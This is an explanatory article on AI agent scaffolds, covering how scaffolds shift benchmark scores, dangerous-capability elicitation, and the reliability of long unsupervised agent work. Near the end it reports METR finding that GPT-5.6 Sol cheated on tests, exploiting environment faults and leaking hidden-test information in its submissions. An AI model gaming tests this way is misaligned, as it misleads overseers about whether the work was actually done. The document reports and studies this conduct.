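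Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put these parts together for programming. They search a project's files, edit them, run the tests and use the error messages to decide what to change next. Programming suits the loop because many actions produce an observation the model can use to check its work. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, is closer to AutoGPT's original idea of a general-purpose agent. Users of all these systems must still choose, as AutoGPT's users did, between approving each action and letting the agent run on its own.

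### AutoGPT today

The company behind AutoGPT, Significant Gravitas, raised $12 million in October 2023 and has since turned the project into a platform for building and running agents. AutoGPT's website offers a visual agent builder, a version that users can install on their own machines with one command, and a Slack agent that runs team meetings and answers helpdesk questions. The site compares the product with n8n and other tools for automating office work.

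The original AutoGPT program is still available as one of the project's older parts. According to the project's GitHub page, it is under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, while the new platform is under the more restrictive Polyform Shield licence. In one of the page's examples for the platform, a user posts a video, and the software transcribes it, picks out the most striking quotes, writes a summary and publishes a post on social media. The steps always run in the same order, so this is a chain, although it is called an "agent".

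## How far the scaffold changes measured capability

Kinniment and colleagues thought a better scaffold might raise their agents' scores. Later studies have measured the scaffold's effect by changing it while keeping the model the same. Some scores barely changed, but in one test from September 2026, a model's score rose from 63% to 99%.

### Scaffolds measured in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten extra points in maths may take more or less skill than ten in programming. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and three co-authors proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) that would have had the same effect.

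Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C*, and it reaches performance *p* on some test. With a scaffold, it reaches a higher performance, *q*. If a model without the scaffold would need training compute *C*′ to reach *q*, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*.

A gain of 5 means the scaffold improves performance on that test as much as five times the training compute would. The definition assumes that the developer gets the best possible performance from each training budget.

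Davidson and colleagues searched published results, without running new experiments, for cases in which a smaller model with some added technique beat a larger model without it. Their main example of a scaffold is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), an agent that explores possible actions with a form of Monte Carlo tree search and reflects on its failed attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, which implies that LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance on HumanEval by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

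LATS also cost about 80 times as much to run, because it generated five candidates at each of up to eight levels of the tree and made two model calls per candidate. For someone who needs only a few good answers, that would still be far cheaper than training a stronger model. Suppose GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, GPT-3.5 cost a tenth of that, and one ordinary answer costs a cent. LATS would add 79 cents per problem, so it would take about 57 million problems for the added cost to reach the $45 million difference in training costs.

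The estimate for LATS is rough, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute either model had taken. Another estimate is much less certain. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, while GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10<sup>39/15</sup>, or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two data points.

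Davidson and colleagues did not estimate a gain for Tree of Thoughts because they found too little data. Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 scores would support a rough bound by the same reasoning as for LATS, since GPT-3.5 with tree search solved 19% of the games and GPT-4 with direct prompting solved 7.3%. But that bound would be of little use for other tasks. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a high gain may only mean that extra training does little to raise scores on the test used.

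The measure is also undefined for many agents. A model without a scaffold can't open a web page or run a program, however much compute its developer uses to train it, so *C*′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead, but in 2023 they found little data for this.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made such a comparison. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times with each of three scaffolds:

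- ReAct is the loop from the previous section, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater uses the same model in three roles. The planner writes a short plan, the actor carries it out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a detailed plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

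The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Level 2. A software defect ended 314 runs in the study, all with Claude models in the second and third scaffolds. The "all runs" columns count these runs as wrong, and the "defect removed" columns leave them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater, all runs | Planner-Actor-Rater, defect removed | Planner-then-executor, all runs | Planner-then-executor, defect removed |
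|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 74.4 | 59.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

The paper's headline figure excludes crashed runs and gives a gap of 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold for Opus. If crashed runs are counted as wrong, that gap falls to 14 points, and the largest in the study is Haiku's 23 points on Level 1. The true gap for Opus probably lies between 14 and 28. Counting crashed runs as wrong is too harsh, because a crash doesn't show whether the model would have found the answer. But the crashes occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long history, so those runs may have been on harder questions, and excluding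 them may be too generous.

GPT-5.5's highest and lowest scores across the three scaffolds differed by only 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2. A small gap can easily be chance, since the highest of three scores always exceeds the lowest unless all three are equal. No two scaffolds differed for GPT-5.5 by more than chance could explain.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a browser that the model operated itself, while Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor both had the same search tool and text editor. A comparison with ReAct therefore measures the effect of the tools as well as the loop. Opus's Level 2 scores with the other two scaffolds differed by 4 points with all runs counted and by 1 point without the defective ones, and either difference could be chance. Haiku did 20 to 26 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater, whereas Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor.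 We can't tell whether Opus did badly with ReAct because of ReAct's tools or because Opus benefits from any separate planning.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the defective runs removed, this held on Level 1, where the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction. The levels may differ because a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability on hard tasks, or because Level 1 was too easy for the stronger models to show much difference.

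However, the rejection depends on including ReAct. Between the two scaffolds that have the same tools, the Level 2 gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are 26, 3.5 and 1.3 points, which is the order Starace predicted. The study therefore leaves open whether better models need less help from the structure of the loop.

Starace ran all of this with reasoning turned off. The original plan was to leave it on, but the cost varied too unpredictably in trial runs. A reasoning model can plan and check its work within one call, so a separate planner or rater might help it less.

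The structured scaffolds also achieved more with fewer tool calls. On Level 2, the models averaged 22 per attempt with ReAct, 8.8 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the study's best Level 2 score, at 86%, and its lowest Level 2 cost, at about 23 cents per correct answer. Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20 per correct answer, partly because some runs used tokens before crashing.

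### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost at each reasoning-effort setting.

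| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost to nearest $100, Standard | Cost to nearest $100, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
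| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results with each scaffold and come from different effort settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high".

The two scaffolds differ in what the model retains between turns. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes, and it may have to work out again anything it leaves out. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Among the games Astra solved with both scaffolds at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

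ARC Prize did not report separate tests of the two features. But the Provider Adapter scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the improvement came from keeping more of the conversation.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so its scores are the right ones for comparing models. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. The higher score is better evidence on the narrower question of whether Astra can learn such games at all.

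OpenAI had already objected to the Standard results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's scaffold. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, though ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed a large effect too.

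According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits it made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Whether models keep their ranking

A scaffold could change every model's score without changing the models' ranking, for example by adding ten points to each. Starace cites Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) as evidence that rankings stay stable even when scores do not.

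Ndzomga wanted to make agent tests cheaper by running fewer tasks. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In one experiment, Ndzomga left out all the agents built on a particular scaffold, chose a small set of tasks using the other agents, and checked how well results on those tasks predicted the omitted agents' results on the full test. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. Predictions of actual scores were less accurate, explaining about 65% of the variation. The simple rule of keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved worked well for rankings.

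In Ndzomga's study, an "agent" is a model together with its scaffold. Suppose model A beats model B with one scaffold and loses to it with another. A small set of tasks could reproduce both results perfectly, and its correlation with the full set would be high even though the models had swapped places. The study shows that a short test can often replace a long one, but it doesn't show whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

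Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested that directly. They analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and separated the differences between models into two parts. One part, with variance σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup>, stays the same whichever scaffold the models use. The other, with variance σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup>, comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. With enough tasks to average out chance, the agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds is

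σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup>).

A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect this number. If the two variances are equal, the agreement is 0.5, and adding tasks can't raise it. Averaging each model's results over several scaffolds helps, because it divides σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup> by the number of scaffolds. With four scaffolds, the reliability of the averaged ranking would be 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8.

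Measured agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Such a leaderboard is therefore a more reliable guide for choosing between finished products than for judging which model is best. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks that supplied most of their data, so the figure for any one of these benchmarks is imprecise.

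Starace's results are consistent with this. Excluding the defective runs, a different model scores highest on Level 2 with each scaffold: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Counting all runs, GPT-5.5 leads with both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance.

In other cases, a scaffold shifts every model's score in the same direction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with three models and four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 20 to 27 percentage points, and ReAct scored lowest with all three models. The experiment used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and none of the gaps is statistically significant by itself.

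### Testing for dangerous abilities

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and scaffolds to get a model to show its full ability in a test. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. A low score may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Testers differ in how much elicitation they do. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of time horizons (the length of task an agent can complete) and did less for the others. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. Starace also cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more.

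People other than the model's developer can improve the scaffold after release, at little cost. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at $30 million to $90 million, which few organisations can afford. A new scaffold may need no training, so anyone with access to the model can try one. Governments that regulate only large training runs would not notice the resulting gains in capability.

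Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available at the time. Because better techniques may follow, they also propose a safety buffer, in which a developer restricts a model before its test results reach the level considered dangerous. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. A model could meet that threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding one time in ten on half the tasks and never on the rest.

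It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Suppose a developer considers a score of 80% dangerous and sets a buffer of 15 points, so that restrictions begin at 65%. If a dangerous-capability test behaved like ARC-AGI-3, a model could score 62.7% with one scaffold, which is too low to trigger the restrictions, and 98.6% with another. A buffer wide enough to cover that gap would also restrict many models that never become dangerous. Davidson and colleagues list as an open question whether there is a ceiling on the combined gain from all such techniques. An answer would help developers choose the size of the buffer.

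Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold used first. This is affordable for many ordinary benchmarks. Ndzomga calculates that running one agent on a group of them typically costs about $800, although a single run on GAIA can cost as much as $2,829.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company could also monitor how customers use its model after release and block risky scaffolds, which would reduce the need for a large buffer. This only works while the model runs on the company's own service, because once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model in a scaffold the company never sees.

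## Why reliability limits unsupervised use

A benchmark score is the share of tasks an agent completes, judged against known correct results. Someone who leaves an agent to do real work unsupervised usually has no such results to check against. The score then matters less than how fast mistakes accumulate over a long job and whether anything catches them.

### Success over many steps

Suppose a job has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the job, then

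*P*(success) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, it has an even chance of finishing a job of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the job ten times as long. The improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps, which is the illusion that the title of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) refers to.

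The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own mistakes. If a coding agent tests each edit and fixes 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time.

Errors already in a model's context also make further errors more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning". An agent stuck in a loop, as AutoGPT often was, wastes every step that follows.

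Jobs also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its 100-step jobs and 98.1% on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 53% of the jobs instead of the 37% expected if all jobs were equally hard. It completes about 90% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, so the overall rate of 53% is far from its success rate on either kind.

### A constant failure rate

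Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

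Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

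*T*<sub>80</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 *T*<sub>50</sub>.

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If its 50% horizon were ten hours, its 80% horizon would be 3 hours 13 minutes, its 90% horizon about an hour and a half, and its 99% horizon less than nine minutes.

Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

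People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so a constant rate would predict 0.4% success. Ord gives this figure as 6.25%, an arithmetic slip that understates how far people exceeded the prediction.

### Why Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit

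In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original tasks. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and even the lower end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a similar gap. Its 50% horizon of about 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours under the same assumption, but METR's curve put it at roughly 70 minutes.

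Some of the gap comes from the way METR draws the curve. In a second note, on its modelling choices, METR (2026) explains that it models the success rate as

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. Because β shapes the whole curve, results on very short and very long tasks affect the 80% horizon too.

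Failures on easy tasks have an especially large effect on the estimated horizons. The fitting method penalises a failure by the logarithm of its predicted probability, so a failure on a task where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as one where it gives 50%. A few failures on short tasks therefore flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

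In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The mistake had generally lowered the 80% horizons, including those METR had published for Opus 4.5. Errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizons. METR estimates that correcting for them might raise these horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out anything between no change and 50%. There were also few tasks of the relevant length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's underlying data had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long.

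Differences between tasks of equal length account for more of the gap. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, calculates the 80% horizon using two definitions of 80% success. The latest model in the data had a horizon of about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but about five minutes for a task picked at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

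METR's figure for the same model, probably Opus 4.5 on an enlarged set of tasks, was 42 minutes. In the comments on the post, METR's researchers replied that their method already comes close to measuring success on a random task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because many tasks have only an estimated human completion time, and errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. On this evidence, a company can't assume that an agent will complete four in five of its tasks correctly if they are shorter than a published 80% horizon.

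### Repeating the same task

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could have an even chance on each task, or it could always complete half of them and always fail the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows a pattern between these two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

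The measure pass<sup>k</sup> brings out this difference. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which must handle the same kind of request correctly for every customer. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

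pass<sup>k</sup> = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The tester then averages over all tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass<sup>1</sup> is 75%, pass<sup>2</sup> is 54% and pass<sup>4</sup> is 21%. The best-of-100 scores for the Game of 24 went the other way, since they required only one success in many attempts.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass<sup>8</sup> on the retail tasks was below 25%. For a rough comparison with the newer GPT-5 results, suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results. Its average would be 50% and its pass<sup>8</sup> would be 33%. If it had an even chance on every task, its average would be the same, but its pass<sup>8</sup> would be only 0.4%. Retrying a task GPT-5 can't do will therefore mostly fail, but users can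 rely on it more than its average suggests for tasks it does well.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites two analyses of METR's data that show the same pattern. An agent's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding once.

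Repeated runs also bear on whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Here *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found *k* values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is much closer to METR's figure of 27 minutes than the 93 minutes a constant rate gives.

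But a falling failure rate can appear even if no agent improves during a run. When easy and hard tasks are mixed, most attempts at the hard ones fail early, so the surviving attempts are mainly at easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a falling curve like Hamilton's is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate stays constant, falls or rises during a task. If it is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for one. A falling rate would make it shorter still. The measured horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests that the failure rate rises during the task.

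Zhao found the same result for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose times came from people who had completed them. The result also depends on assumptions that nobody can check with this data, and it might only mean that the time a task takes people is a rough measure of how hard it is for an agent.

The two curves give similar horizons near 50% reliability, but at 99% Hamilton's curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concludes that the data can't show which curve is right.

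### When several agents work together

Dividing a job among agents adds handovers, where details can be lost, as when METR's password-stealing agent left out the student's university. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied how agents fail in seven popular multi-agent frameworks. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated runs, from which they identified 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share, based on just over 200 runs. The examples in the table come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same categories to its own agents.

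| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 21% | Stopping too early, not checking the result, approving a wrong result |

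These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often multi-agent systems fail. Many of the failures can also happen with a single agent, such as repeated steps (15.7% of the failures in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*) and actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning (13.2%).

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. Their evidence predates the models of 2026, which may lose track of a task less often. But some of the failures start before the model does anything, and even a stronger model can't take account of a condition that its instructions leave out.

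### Time horizons in late 2026

METR's estimates have grown much faster than its ability to check them. Its longest tasks are about 30 hours, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

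| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. For unsupervised use, the cheating matters more than the time horizon, because passing a test is poor evidence that the agent finished the work if it can find out what the test contains.

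On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

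The update also tested the models on work without a simple right answer, and they did badly. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

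According to OpenAI's figures from September 2026, people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed. A success rate that includes those tasks measures what a person and an agent can do together, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do unsupervised.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The result matches METR's, though two papers are a small sample. The agents could keep working for days but lacked the judgement to turn that work into an answer.

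### Porting Bun in 11 days

The clearest case of long, mostly automated work in 2026 is the port of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to move 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the outcome, and the main account of the port comes from the engineer who did it.

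The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among four separate copies of the project, with 16 Claude agents working on each. The agents rewrote all the code in about two days, and each change went through two further reviews for faults before an agent committed it. Sumner had barred slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so nobody knew at that stage whether the new code would run. None of it compiled, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time.

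That is about one error for every 335 lines of the original. If every line had needed to be right the first time, a success rate of 99.7% per line would have made it practically impossible to finish the port. It worked because the compiler found these errors and reported where they were, so each one took a little time to fix and left the rest of the port intact.

A compiler can't check whether a program does what it should, but Bun had a test suite with a million assertions that check its behaviour. The suite did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run it on the new version without having agents translate it. Translation could have introduced the same misunderstanding into the code and its tests. The old program also served as a complete specification, so an agent that was unsure what a function should do could read the working version.

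Tests alone were not enough. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner recalls that he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and beyond, reading their output for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the loop that was producing it. He could not have read all of the new code, which ran to more than a million lines, but he was supervising the process that produced it. He also knew the program better than almost anyone, and a less experienced engineer might have missed faults in the agents' procedure.

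In July, Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files, evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust port to its users. This shows that the company trusted the port, but not how many faults the tests had missed.

A reliable check is not always enough, either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can verify an entry by measuring the training time. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run improving an already fast version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, while METR estimated that people need about $2,500 for each 1%. Agents were cheaper than people only on small budgets. The speedrun agents needed ideas that nobody had tried, whereas Bun's agents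 had a working program to copy.

### Where an agent can work alone

How reliable an agent must be depends on what an unnoticed failure costs. Let *s* be the money saved by leaving one run unsupervised, *L* the loss if the run fails and nobody notices, and *p* the agent's success rate. Leaving it alone pays on average only if (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *s*, or

*p* > 1 − *s*/*L*.

If supervision costs $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $5,000, the agent must succeed more than 98% of the time for unsupervised use to save money. METR uses the same 98% figure for some tasks that are hard to verify or where reliability is critical, and cites it as one reason a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task.

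If an automatic check catches 95% of failures before they cause any loss, the expected loss is twenty times smaller, and the required success rate falls from 98% to 60%. The user still pays for the failed runs but can discard them and try again. This is why long programming jobs with good tests are now practical, while much shorter jobs without tests are not.

Firms also need limits on agents that never produce a result to check. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a collection of 63 documented failures in working deployments, which included runaway loops, endless retries and agents that used up their budgets. A cap on steps or spending stops all of these, but it also ends some runs that would have succeeded. A cap doesn't catch an agent that finishes on time with a wrong answer, so a firm also needs a person or a test to check the answers.

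Showing that an agent has reached 98% or 99% reliability is also difficult. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks in a row without failing. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks themselves, and no public test comes close to that. A company that handles thousands of similar requests can collect such evidence from its own records, as long as people check the outcomes and the requests don't change much.

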